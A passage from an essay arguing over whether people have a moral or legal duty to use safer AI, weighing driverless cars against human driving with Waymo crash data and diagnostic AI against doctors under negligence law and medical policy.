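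This reply commits them to counting danger to oneself as a harm, so a driverless car must also be safe enough for the person inside it. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. A driverless car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, and a careful person might be at greater risk riding in it than driving. They expect engineers to close that gap quickly.

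Bhargava and Berkey don't define a "significantly higher" risk, but they think any plausible view would include even a 5 or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury when it falls on a large population. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Justia Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a legal column from 2016, puts the previous year's road deaths at almost 40,000, or about one for every 75 million miles. If human driving were 10% riskier than the alternative, about 3,600 fewer people would die each year if everyone switched. But if one person who drives 10,000 miles a year switched, their annual chance of causing or suffering a death would fall by only about 1 in 80,000. The premise is about what one person may do, and at that scale it is less obvious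 that 10% is significant.

### The comparison with drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey support their premise by asking why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver imposes more risk on others than he would sober, and he could easily avoid this by finding a lift or waiting. They think the best explanation is a slightly stronger premise, that one must choose the less risky means even if it is modestly more burdensome. Anyone who accepts this must also accept the original premise. A driverless car would also be less inconvenient than staying sober, since its owner could leave at any time.

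Bhargava and Berkey see no reason why an unnecessary risk should matter less when it comes from using a car properly, as a sober driver does, than from misusing it, as a drunk driver does. *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* considers the objection that the law requires only that cars be safe enough and doesn't make everyone drive a Volvo. But what counts as safe enough changes as equipment improves. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and nobody would now defend selling a car without them.

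A better objection is that drunk driving also violates a narrower principle, which forbids greatly increasing the danger to others for a small convenience. Driving a car that is 10% riskier than the alternative doesn't violate that principle. Bhargava and Berkey say their comparison doesn't require the two differences in risk to be similar in size. Even if so, the wrongness of drunk driving lends little support to a threshold as low as 5 or 10%. The objection loses its force if driverless cars are several times safer.

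Many people enjoy driving and would lose that pleasure in a driverless car. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest sacrifice, since enjoying alcohol doesn't excuse drunk driving, and enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and race tracks. The philosopher William Ratoff, by contrast, defends a right to drive. People who are frightened of being driven by a machine have a stronger case than enthusiasts. Justia Verdict compares them with people who fear flying, whom nobody forces to fly even though it is safer than driving. Bhargava and Berkey take into account any setback to a person's interests, so giving up driving could be more than a modest sacrifice for someone with a severe phobia, and their argument would then excuse her for continuing to drive.

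### The comparison with vaccination

A wrong act needn't be illegal, so Bhargava and Berkey argue separately for a ban on making, selling and buying new ordinary cars for public roads. They don't want to outlaw driving at once, because most people couldn't afford to replace their cars. As long as driverless cars cost more, governments could offer tax credits for buying them, tax ordinary cars more heavily, or buy old cars back.

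Bhargava and Berkey argue for banning human driving by analogy with compulsory vaccination. Someone who refuses a vaccine can still infect other people, and when almost everyone accepts it, the disease stops spreading even to those who can't have it. Driverless cars may also protect people better as they become more common, because they can share information and coordinate their movements. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates, reported by the European Commission, that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On these figures, each percentage point up to 10% saves 110 lives a year, while each point between 50% and 90% saves about 300.

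They think the case for the ban is, if anything, stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination. A vaccine carries a small risk distinct from that of the disease, whereas a passenger in a driverless car faces the same kinds of risk as a driver, only smaller. Unlike a ban on selling cars, a vaccine mandate also interferes with people's bodies.

The estimates are forecasts about fleets that don't exist, and the available evidence comes from driverless cars surrounded almost entirely by human drivers. That evidence can show whether one person's switch to a driverless car protects others, which is enough to support an individual duty to switch, but not that the benefit accelerates as more people switch. Bhargava and Berkey agree that this duty doesn't depend on the benefit accelerating.

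Sparrow and Howard also expect human and driverless cars to share the roads for many years, since owners keep their cars for about a decade. They think the most likely laws would either require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, or ban people from taking the wheel of a car that can drive itself. Mixed traffic has its own dangers, because human drivers may learn to cut in front of driverless cars that always give way.

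### What the crash figures show

Bhargava and Berkey based their optimism about safety partly on the estimate that human error causes at least 90% of crashes. That estimate alone can't show that machines would do better, since machines make errors too. There is now direct evidence, mostly from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo (2026) released its latest figures on 24 September, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles for Waymo and for human drivers in the same areas.

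| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious injury or death: Waymo | Serious injury or death: humans | Airbag deployed: Waymo | Airbag deployed: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.77 |
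| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

The method comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the first 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the advantage has held steady while the mileage has grown almost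 fortyfold.

To build the human benchmark, the researchers took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car's record is like that of a single driver, so counting crashes would make the humans in this example look twice as safe as they are.

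People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the injury crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This is the most debatable step. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo, at 0.67, would still have about 74% fewer.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. From the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, researchers picked out the crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. Its rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers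 in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's technical paper, *Rise of the machines*, adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while others ran into them 40% less often.

### The limits of the comparison

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver could fairly ask for a comparison with people like herself, but nobody can calculate their crash rate without knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody knows that. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, she would need a rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. Critics cited by Infobae also object that the average includes old cars, and say the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. But the age of the cars seems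 to explain little of the gap. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

The safety comparison also depends on where the cars drive. According to Quartz, analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes do less damage, and weighting the benchmark by area may not fully correct for this difference in speed limits. The figures also don't measure how the cars would perform in snow, which the five areas rarely get, or on freeways, where 22% of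 human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Inquirer adds that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people inside to hurt. This matters less to the moral argument, which concerns the risk to people outside the car, than to a passenger choosing a taxi. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, yet Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

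Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report a separate result for them. At the national average rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths in 271 million miles, so one or two deaths either way would completely change the comparison. Waymo also produced most of the analysis. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

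None of these limits is nearly large enough to erase the gap. The human rate of injury crashes is more than five times Waymo's, and Bhargava and Berkey's argument requires a difference of only 5 or 10%. Their fourth condition very probably holds for Waymo's cars on the city streets where they operate. We can't conclude the same about driverless cars in general because, as IIHS notes, the other companies don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but that mix doesn't show how often any company's cars crash.

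### Whether anyone can buy such a car

Bhargava and Berkey's other three conditions aren't met for private buyers. Level 5 cars don't exist, according to the institute. The widely available cars with automation are level 2, and level 3 cars are very rare. Waymo's level 4 cars have the good safety record, but the company offers rides in them and doesn't sell them to the public.

A level 2 car, which the driver must supervise, is no substitute for a driverless one. The institute warns that supervising is monotonous, so attention slips, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Sparrow and Howard foresaw this problem, citing estimates that a person who has stopped paying attention needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to understand the road again. That is too long if a child runs out from behind a parked car. Someone who buys an ordinary car in 2026 is therefore not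 refusing a safer one that she could have bought.

Rides are a harder case. Bhargava and Berkey restrict their conclusion to level 5 cars, but their first premise contains nothing about levels of automation, and they judge each trip by what the alternatives would cost that person. Suppose a visitor to Phoenix plans to rent a car for a single trip across town, and a Waymo would take her there as quickly for the same money. All four conditions appear to hold for her, so under the premise she should take the Waymo. The conditions may not hold for a resident who already owns a car, because driving costs her little beyond fuel and a robotaxi fare could easily be more than modestly higher. Anyone travelling beyond the service area has no driverless option. It is also unclear whether the visitor should prefer a Waymo to a taxi with a human driver, because Waymo says there are no public crash rates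 for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

If someone starts selling a driverless car with a safety record like Waymo's at an ordinary price, many more people will be in the visitor's position. They won't be able to escape the argument by buying an ordinary car and then pointing out that it is cheaper to keep driving it, because Bhargava and Berkey hold that if the purchase was wrong, the driving that follows is wrong too. Until then, their premise mainly affects habits unrelated to automation. They accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already, because the driver would lose little by staying at home and would spare strangers the risk.

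## Why accuracy alone may not set the standard of care

A measured difference in risk is nearly enough to make the case against human driving, but Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, denies that it is enough in medicine. A passenger doesn't have to know why a driverless car braked, but a doctor using a diagnostic program has to decide what to do about its output and answer for that decision. Berz also holds that nobody has a duty to use such a program unless it meets her conditions of approval, endorsement and transparency.

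### Why a better record may not create a duty

Doctors deciding whether to rely on a program would want to know how often it is wrong and whether it would improve their decisions. Berz thinks doctors can seldom find out either. Developers publish figures from their own training and validation data, which may not resemble a doctor's patients. Berz cites studies in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Many such models were trained on old health records and do badly with unusual patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs. Doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know it met clear standards of safety and efficacy. The CE and UKCA marks, which allow a medical device onto the European and British markets, don't give them the same assurance about a program.

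Berz thinks that even if the record is sound, a claimant would have to show that the program's superiority was decisive for the particular patient and doctor, which is rarely possible. She compares the problem to the one in *XYZ Ltd v Schering*, an English case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injuries, in which the court had to decide whether population statistics could prove what caused the harm.

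This part of Berz's argument treats two legal questions as one. Causation concerns what happened to one patient, and statistics may well be weak evidence of that. Breach concerns whether the doctor took reasonable care at the time, when nobody could know which patients the program would help. The program's general record was then the best guide available, just as the number of live rounds is the best guide for a prisoner choosing between two revolvers. Berz has a stronger argument when she doubts the record itself. A developer's figures may be a poor guide to how the program will perform on a hospital's patients until someone independent has tested it on similar people, and her conditions for a duty are largely meant to ensure that this testing happens.

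### When a doctor must use a tool

Berz's first condition is regulatory approval, because nobody can have a duty to do something careless, and using an unapproved device would be strong evidence of negligence. Most diagnostic AI falls into the middle classes of medical device, which an outside body must review. The patient must also have given valid consent. She needn't understand how the program works, just as she needn't understand how a drug works. But if her doctor knows that the program is less reliable for a group she belongs to, he may have to tell her.

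Approval legally allows doctors to use a tool but doesn't require them to. The second condition is endorsement by a body such as a medical Royal College or the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Regulators mostly check safety and technical compliance, while NICE also considers whether a tool works in the clinic and is worth its cost. English judges already use NICE guidelines as evidence. A doctor who follows one usually has a good defence, but departing from one without explanation risks a finding of negligence. Berz thinks courts could justifiably treat endorsed AI tools the same way, so that not using one would be negligent unless the doctor had a good reason.

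Her third condition is transparency before use. Doctors need to know what the tool is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly. A radiologist who knew that all the training scans came from one make of scanner could check whether her hospital used the same make. Berz favours techniques that show which facts about patients most influence a model's predictions, or how a prediction changes when only one fact varies, but she doesn't ask developers to make the model fully understandable.

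Once a tool meets these conditions, Berz expects doctors to use it or explain why they didn't, and she accepts only some explanations.

| Reason for not using an endorsed tool | Acceptable to Berz? |
|---|---|
| The tool was unavailable | Yes |
| The patient's case was well outside what the tool was designed for | Yes |
| The patient refused it after a proper explanation | Yes |
| There is evidence of systematic bias in its training data | Yes |
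| There is evidence that it doesn't suit the doctor's patients | Yes |
| The doctor feels uneasy about it | No |
| The doctor has heard or had a few bad experiences of it | No |

The radiologist who has always read her scans alone would therefore need a better reason than habit. But she may not yet have a duty to use the program, because her hospital tested it only on its own past scans. Berz has endorsement by national bodies in mind, and a hospital's own test, however careful, might not count. Berz's list of excuses also omits the case of a radiologist whose audited record is better than the program's. It should be included, since Berz insists on comparing a program with the individual doctor.

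Formal endorsement may matter less over time. If a tool becomes generally accepted for some purpose, Berz expects professional custom to set the standard of care, and courts would then treat a doctor's failure to use it like any other departure from ordinary practice.

### When a doctor must follow the output

A doctor who has switched the program on may still disagree with it. Berz says the doctor can have a duty to follow it only if it is also interpretable, meaning that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this output for this patient. In one of Berz's examples, a program reports a malignancy risk of 0.72, which a doctor can't check from the number alone. A better display would list the features behind the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, give a margin of uncertainty, and warn the doctor if the patient was unlike those in the training data.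 For scans, a saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output, so the radiologist can see whether the program reacted to a suspicious patch or to something irrelevant at the edge of the picture.

Even then, the duty is modest. When an endorsed tool makes a confident recommendation within its intended scope and in line with prevailing standards, Berz thinks a reasonable doctor should at least consider it, and have a clinical reason if she departs from it. Disagreeing with the tool doesn't by itself make her negligent.

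Following an algorithm's output can also be negligent. Berz imagines a program that fails to flag a brain tumour and a doctor who therefore orders no further tests. If NICE had recommended the program, the doctor would initially have a good defence. She could lose that defence by using the program outside its intended scope or by failing to investigate when the saliency map contradicted the prediction. If a mistake could be grave and she can find no reason for the output, she may have to confirm it by conventional means.

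Berz therefore wants doctors to record both the program's output and why they accepted or rejected it. Courts sometimes hold a gap in the evidence against whoever should have filled it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. A court might treat a hospital that kept no record of its program's outputs the same way. If the doctor and the program still disagree, Berz suggests that a second doctor could review the case alongside the program's analysis.

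Interpretability is the most doubtful of Berz's conditions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. If trials showed that patients did better when radiologists acted on a program's flags, the lack of an explanation would be a weak excuse for ignoring a flag or refusing to use the program. Berz could answer that explanations help doctors notice when a usually reliable program has gone wrong. But she concedes that explanations can also overwhelm doctors, so researchers would need to test whether they help.

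### When a profession's custom is no defence

Berz builds on English cases that leave most of the standard of care to the medical profession. In *Bolam*, a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy when staff neither gave him relaxant drugs nor held him down. Doctors at the time differed over both precautions, so the defendants were not negligent. In *Bolitho*, a child died after doctors failed to intubate him, and the defendants won because the court found that a reasonable professional judgment supported not intubating. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a court can rely on experts' opinion of a practice only if they have weighed its risks and benefits.

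Deferring to custom makes cases more predictable and protects defendants from a judge's prejudices. It also penalises doctors who innovate. If a new method is better on average but harms one patient, the doctor who tried it may be liable, while colleagues who kept to the old method are safe. *Bolitho* partly corrects this by allowing courts to find that new research or better technology has made a medical consensus out of date. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), where a GP had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The risk of serious harm was small, but the court found the decision indefensible.

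American judges have gone further. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few owners of coastal tugs supplied one. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a forecast could save a vessel.

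*Helling v. Carey* (1974) extended this reasoning to doctors. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, and her ophthalmologists had not measured the pressure in her eyes until she was 32. Ophthalmologists didn't routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held her doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the disease could blind her.

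Under the reasoning in *Helling*, a court could find radiologists negligent for leaving an accurate program turned off, even if nearly all of them did so. But it would have to weigh the program's price and its false alarms, since even a harmless test can lead to further checks for many healthy people. Few American courts have followed *Helling* in medical cases, and most have used the profession's custom as the standard.

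That may be changing. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often cite its "restatements" of the law. In May 2024 it approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement moves away from strict reliance on custom and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even when customary practice falls short of them. If a guideline recommended a program and a doctor ignored it, the patient could then argue negligence without relying on what most doctors do. This fits Berz's view fairly well, since the guideline's recommendation is a form of endorsement. The restatement is less helpful to someone who argues from accuracy figures alone.

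### Predictions about malpractice law

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), which Berz quotes, Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predict that malpractice law will go further than Berz would like and require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. They see this as a danger, because doctors who always defer to machines may lose their expertise. In Japan, a 2018 health ministry notice treats AI as a tool and leaves the final diagnosis to the physician. Even so, Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, think that failing to use high-performing AI could eventually become a breach of duty there.

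Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024) argue in *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that American law currently pushes doctors the other way. They imagine a doctor treating a patient with chronic migraines. The standard treatment is an older drug with moderate side effects. A newer drug may work much better, but it has potentially severe side effects and is approved only for another condition. An AI system recommends one of the two drugs, and the doctor follows or rejects the recommendation. She can be liable only if the patient is harmed, which leaves four cases.

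| AI recommends | Was it right? | Doctor prescribes | Doctor probably liable for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drug | No | Older drug | No |
| Older drug | Yes | Newer drug | Yes |
| Newer drug | Yes | Older drug | No |
| Newer drug | No | Newer drug | Yes |

The doctor's liability depends entirely on which drug she prescribes. The AI's advice doesn't affect it, even if the advice was right and she ignored it. Her legally safest course is therefore to prescribe the standard treatment and follow the AI's advice only when it recommends the same thing. Patients may still benefit, since the AI can help her find the standard treatment faster, but they miss out when it recommends something better.

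Price and colleagues don't expect the law to change quickly for doctors who reject good AI advice. American courts usually protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even if that practice is old-fashioned. Price and colleagues think the law will change sooner to protect doctors who follow an AI's unusual advice. In a study they cite, mock jurors were already inclined to be lenient towards such doctors.

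The migraine example overstates the legal risk of acting on an algorithm's result in screening. Prescribing the newer drug departs from the standard of care, but recalling a woman because a program flagged her scan usually doesn't, since radiologists routinely recall women with suspicious scans. However, the law as Price and colleagues describe it still gives radiologists no reason to use the program, because reading scans without it remains accepted practice.

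The two predictions differ mainly on timing. Price and colleagues think that using AI will almost certainly become part of the standard of care eventually, in some specialties before others. But their account also suggests that doctors are reluctant to follow unusual advice from an AI until doing so is standard practice, which can't happen until enough of them do it. A recommendation from NICE or a medical society could break this deadlock by giving a defence to the first doctors who follow the advice. This is a good practical argument for Berz's emphasis on endorsement, whether or not one shares her doubts about statistics.

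### Harm while doctors wait for endorsement

If a program is already better than doctors, patients may suffer while committees decide whether to endorse it. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to reading with AI support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the standard readers 5.0. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, and AI support cut the reading work by 44%. In a country that screened a million women a year, that gap would mean 1,400 more cancers found at screening annually. If endorsement took three years, standard reading would miss about 4,200 cancers that AI-supported reading would have found, yet under Berz's conditions no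 radiologist would have been negligent.

Berz could begin her reply with the same trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, so a cautious body had some reason to wait for the full results. The trial also doesn't show how many lives the extra detections saved, because it didn't measure deaths or how many of those cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were only slightly less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76 without, and chance could explain that difference.

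She could also point to tools that hospitals adopted too soon. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the law had treated doctors as negligent for ignoring any tool with good published figures, they would have had to use tools like this one.

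Berz's conditions also let doctors use a tool before anyone endorses it, provided that it has regulatory approval, the patient has consented, and its use is clinically sound. The delay therefore harms only patients whose doctors choose to wait. This only partly answers the concern about delay, because patients rarely choose their radiologist, and Price and colleagues have shown why many doctors will wait.

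The harm done by delaying adoption depends on how often promising programs turn out to be bad. Suppose ten new programs all look better than doctors in their developers' tests. Seven would each save 20 lives a year, and three would each cause 40 extra deaths a year through errors nobody has noticed. Hospitals that adopted all ten at once would save 20 lives a year overall. If they waited a year for independent tests and adopted only the seven good ones, they would save no lives in the first year and 140 in each later year. But if nine of the ten were good, adopting all ten at once would save 140 lives a year. Hospitals that waited would save 180 a year after the first, so they would need another three and a half years to catch up.

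Adopting all the programs and checking their results during use would be better than either policy if the checks found the bad ones within a year. They may not, since routine use of the sepsis model didn't reveal how poorly it performed.

The objection is therefore a good one against slow endorsement, but not against requiring endorsement at all. Most doctors can't judge a trial of an AI system as well as NICE can, and it would be unfair to call them negligent for waiting for its advice. A radiologist has less excuse for waiting if she has read a large independent trial and her hospital has confirmed the program's results on its own patients. She may be legally safe while she waits, but she knows enough to have a moral reason to use the program. If NICE takes years to act on good evidence, it bears much of the responsibility for the cancers missed in that time.

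### Claims and professional policy in late 2026

No court appears to have found a professional negligent for not using AI yet. In October 2025 Medical Economics quoted an executive at The Doctors Company, a large American malpractice insurer, who knew of no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Berz concluded in March 2026 that doctors had no general duty to follow AI recommendations. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published examples of liability for not using AI, but these are predictions about what courts would do.

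Claims over non-use may also be hard to find in the records. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. Its *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities* concerns a freedom of information request for the number of claims each year, from 2014/15 to 2024/25, in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause. Such a count could identify claims in which an AI system may have contributed to harm. It would probably leave out a claim by a patient whose radiologist had never switched on the AI program, because the record would show only a missed cancer.

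In official guidance for England, updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution describes AI as a tool to support clinical judgement, not a substitute for it, unless someone has explicitly authorised otherwise. It also confirms that its indemnity schemes cover NHS care involving AI. The update came on the day a national commission on regulating healthcare AI published its report, which Edmunds (2026) welcomed on NHS Resolution's behalf in *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report*. Doctors' organisations worry more about the risks of using AI than of refusing it. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility when a defective system harms a patient, because the law doesn't clearly define AI systems as products.

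The American Medical Association holds that physicians should not face penalties for not using AI while regulation, validation and standards of care are still changing. It also opposes hospitals, insurers and governments making the use of AI a condition of a licence or of payment. The association first adopted this policy in 2019, reaffirmed it in 2025, and reproduces it in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026).

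*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution submitted to the American Medical Association in March 2026, called for model legislation declaring that AI will not be used as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also called for a bar on independent medical licences for AI. At the association's annual meeting in June, a committee merged it with two similar resolutions and recommended seeking a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. According to the association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the meeting, the delegates rejected the ban and voted instead to seek laws that set conditions on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. Such tools would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and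 effective. The delegates also asked for a study of how to regulate and license these tools.

This policy lets physicians choose whether to use a tool, but its protection for those who refuse may not last. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the association also plans to help write standards for clinical AI, which could require tools to explain their outputs and cite the evidence behind them. Berz asks for much the same. Once such standards exist and some tools meet them, physicians will find it harder to argue that the standards are still changing.

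## Autonomy and who bears the risk

The American Medical Association wants physicians to remain free to work without AI for now, and people often defend that kind of freedom by appealing to autonomy. The word covers the claims that people may take risks with their own lives, that professionals should decide how to do their own work, and that decision subjects, such as patients and defendants, should have a say in how others judge them. Because these claims belong to different people, a professional who refuses an algorithm in the name of autonomy may be relying on a freedom that belongs to someone else.

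### The freedom to run one's own risks

Most people think a climber is free to leave his rope at home, even if doing so is foolish. The same freedom covers a patient who prefers a doctor's diagnosis to a safer algorithm's, and a person who drives himself on his own land. Driving on a public road also endangers strangers, so anyone who defends human driving there has to explain why those strangers should accept the risk.

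The philosopher William Ratoff gave a detailed answer in 2022. He starts from the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Under this principle, a society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff takes "harm" to mean a violation of rights. A woman who divorces her husband may make him miserable, but she doesn't violate his rights. If causing unhappiness counted as harm, the state could forbid almost anything.

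1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates someone else's rights.
2. A person who drives when she could use a driverless car violates nobody's rights.
3. Therefore, the state may not require people to use driverless cars.

Ratoff sees the right to drive as part of a wider right to act as one pleases and to use one's property responsibly. He thinks the right doesn't depend on how much anyone enjoys driving, and that the general good can't override it. He compares a ban on driving to confiscating 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's wealth, which he thinks would be unjust even if it made the world much better.

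Sparrow and Howard would reject the second premise. On Ratoff's reading, they think people have a right not to face unnecessary risks, which are risks that some alternative would avoid while providing the same benefits. Ratoff accepts that human driving would be unnecessarily risky, and that such a right explains why drunk driving is wrong. But someone who runs in the street when she could use her treadmill at home also slightly raises the chance of knocking over a passer-by, and nobody thinks she violates his rights. Ratoff concludes that the right covers only significant unnecessary risks.

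He then compares an ordinary trip with a drive for pleasure. Suppose a drive exposes other people to a risk X, and the same trip in a driverless car exposes them to a smaller risk Y. Someone who drives for pleasure instead of watching television adds a risk of X. A commuter who drives instead of taking a driverless car adds only X − Y. If the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the commute doesn't either. The comparison holds however safe driverless cars become, because X − Y can never exceed X.

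Ratoff argues that the risk of death from driving is tiny, citing 32,675 American road deaths over 3,026 billion miles in 2014. He gives the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles, but his totals work out to one per 93 million, which strengthens his argument. At the corrected rate, a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of involving a death.

### How large a risk to strangers is too large

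Opponents reply that the strangers put at risk never agreed to it. The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay on driverless cars, holds that people may accept risks to themselves if they understand them, but that it is generally wrong to impose hazards on others without their knowledge or consent. According to the essay, people must use a technology if it significantly lowers a serious risk they impose on others, spreads risk more fairly, doesn't burden them excessively, and has no considerably better alternative.

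Lack of consent doesn't settle the matter, because passers-by don't consent to the risk a runner imposes either. Both sides accept that people may impose some risks on strangers, but they disagree about which ones. Ratoff considers only the size of the risk. Bhargava and Berkey hold that one must not choose a riskier means when a comparable safer one is available, so they also consider what the person would have to give up. The pleasure driver would lose her outing, whereas the commuter would still get to work, so the commuter's smaller risk could be harder to justify than the pleasure driver's larger one. Bhargava and Berkey also think driving for pleasure is often wrong already, so they would reject Ratoff's starting point.

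Ratoff's threshold is also hard to reconcile with requiring indicator lights, which he agrees the state may do because hand signals are unnecessarily dangerous. If the entire risk of a sober drive is too small to violate anyone's rights, hand signals can violate them only by adding more risk than that, which would make the drive more than twice as dangerous. It is hard to believe that hand signals, or driving slightly above the speed limit, add that much risk. A better explanation of the law is that indicator lights prevent some injuries and cost the driver almost nothing. The same explanation would support requiring driverless cars once they cost no more than ordinary cars and serve people as well.

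The size of the risk also depends on whether we count a single trip or a lifetime of driving. At the rate implied by Ratoff's totals, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years has about a 1 in 185 chance of being involved in a death. If driverless cars were five times as safe, using them throughout would remove four-fifths of that risk, or about a 1 in 230 chance. Some of the risk removed is to the driver herself, but the rest, which falls on other people, isn't obviously trivial.

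Even if Ratoff is right, he has shown only that the state may not force people to use driverless cars. He says explicitly that morality may still require it. A right to drive would protect a driver from a ban, but she could still be morally negligent.

### Professional discretion

The radiologist who leaves her program switched off can't claim the freedom to risk her own life, because her patients bear the risk. She could appeal to her professional discretion, which English law respects. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, an article on AI in clinical care, explains that medical professionals decide how to process samples, which tests to run and which treatments to offer, partly because they help oversee NHS spending.

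Most reasons for giving doctors discretion concern patients. A doctor may know something about her patient that no rule covers, and someone who must answer for a decision needs the power to make it. Neither reason justifies letting a doctor work in a way that leaves her patients worse off.

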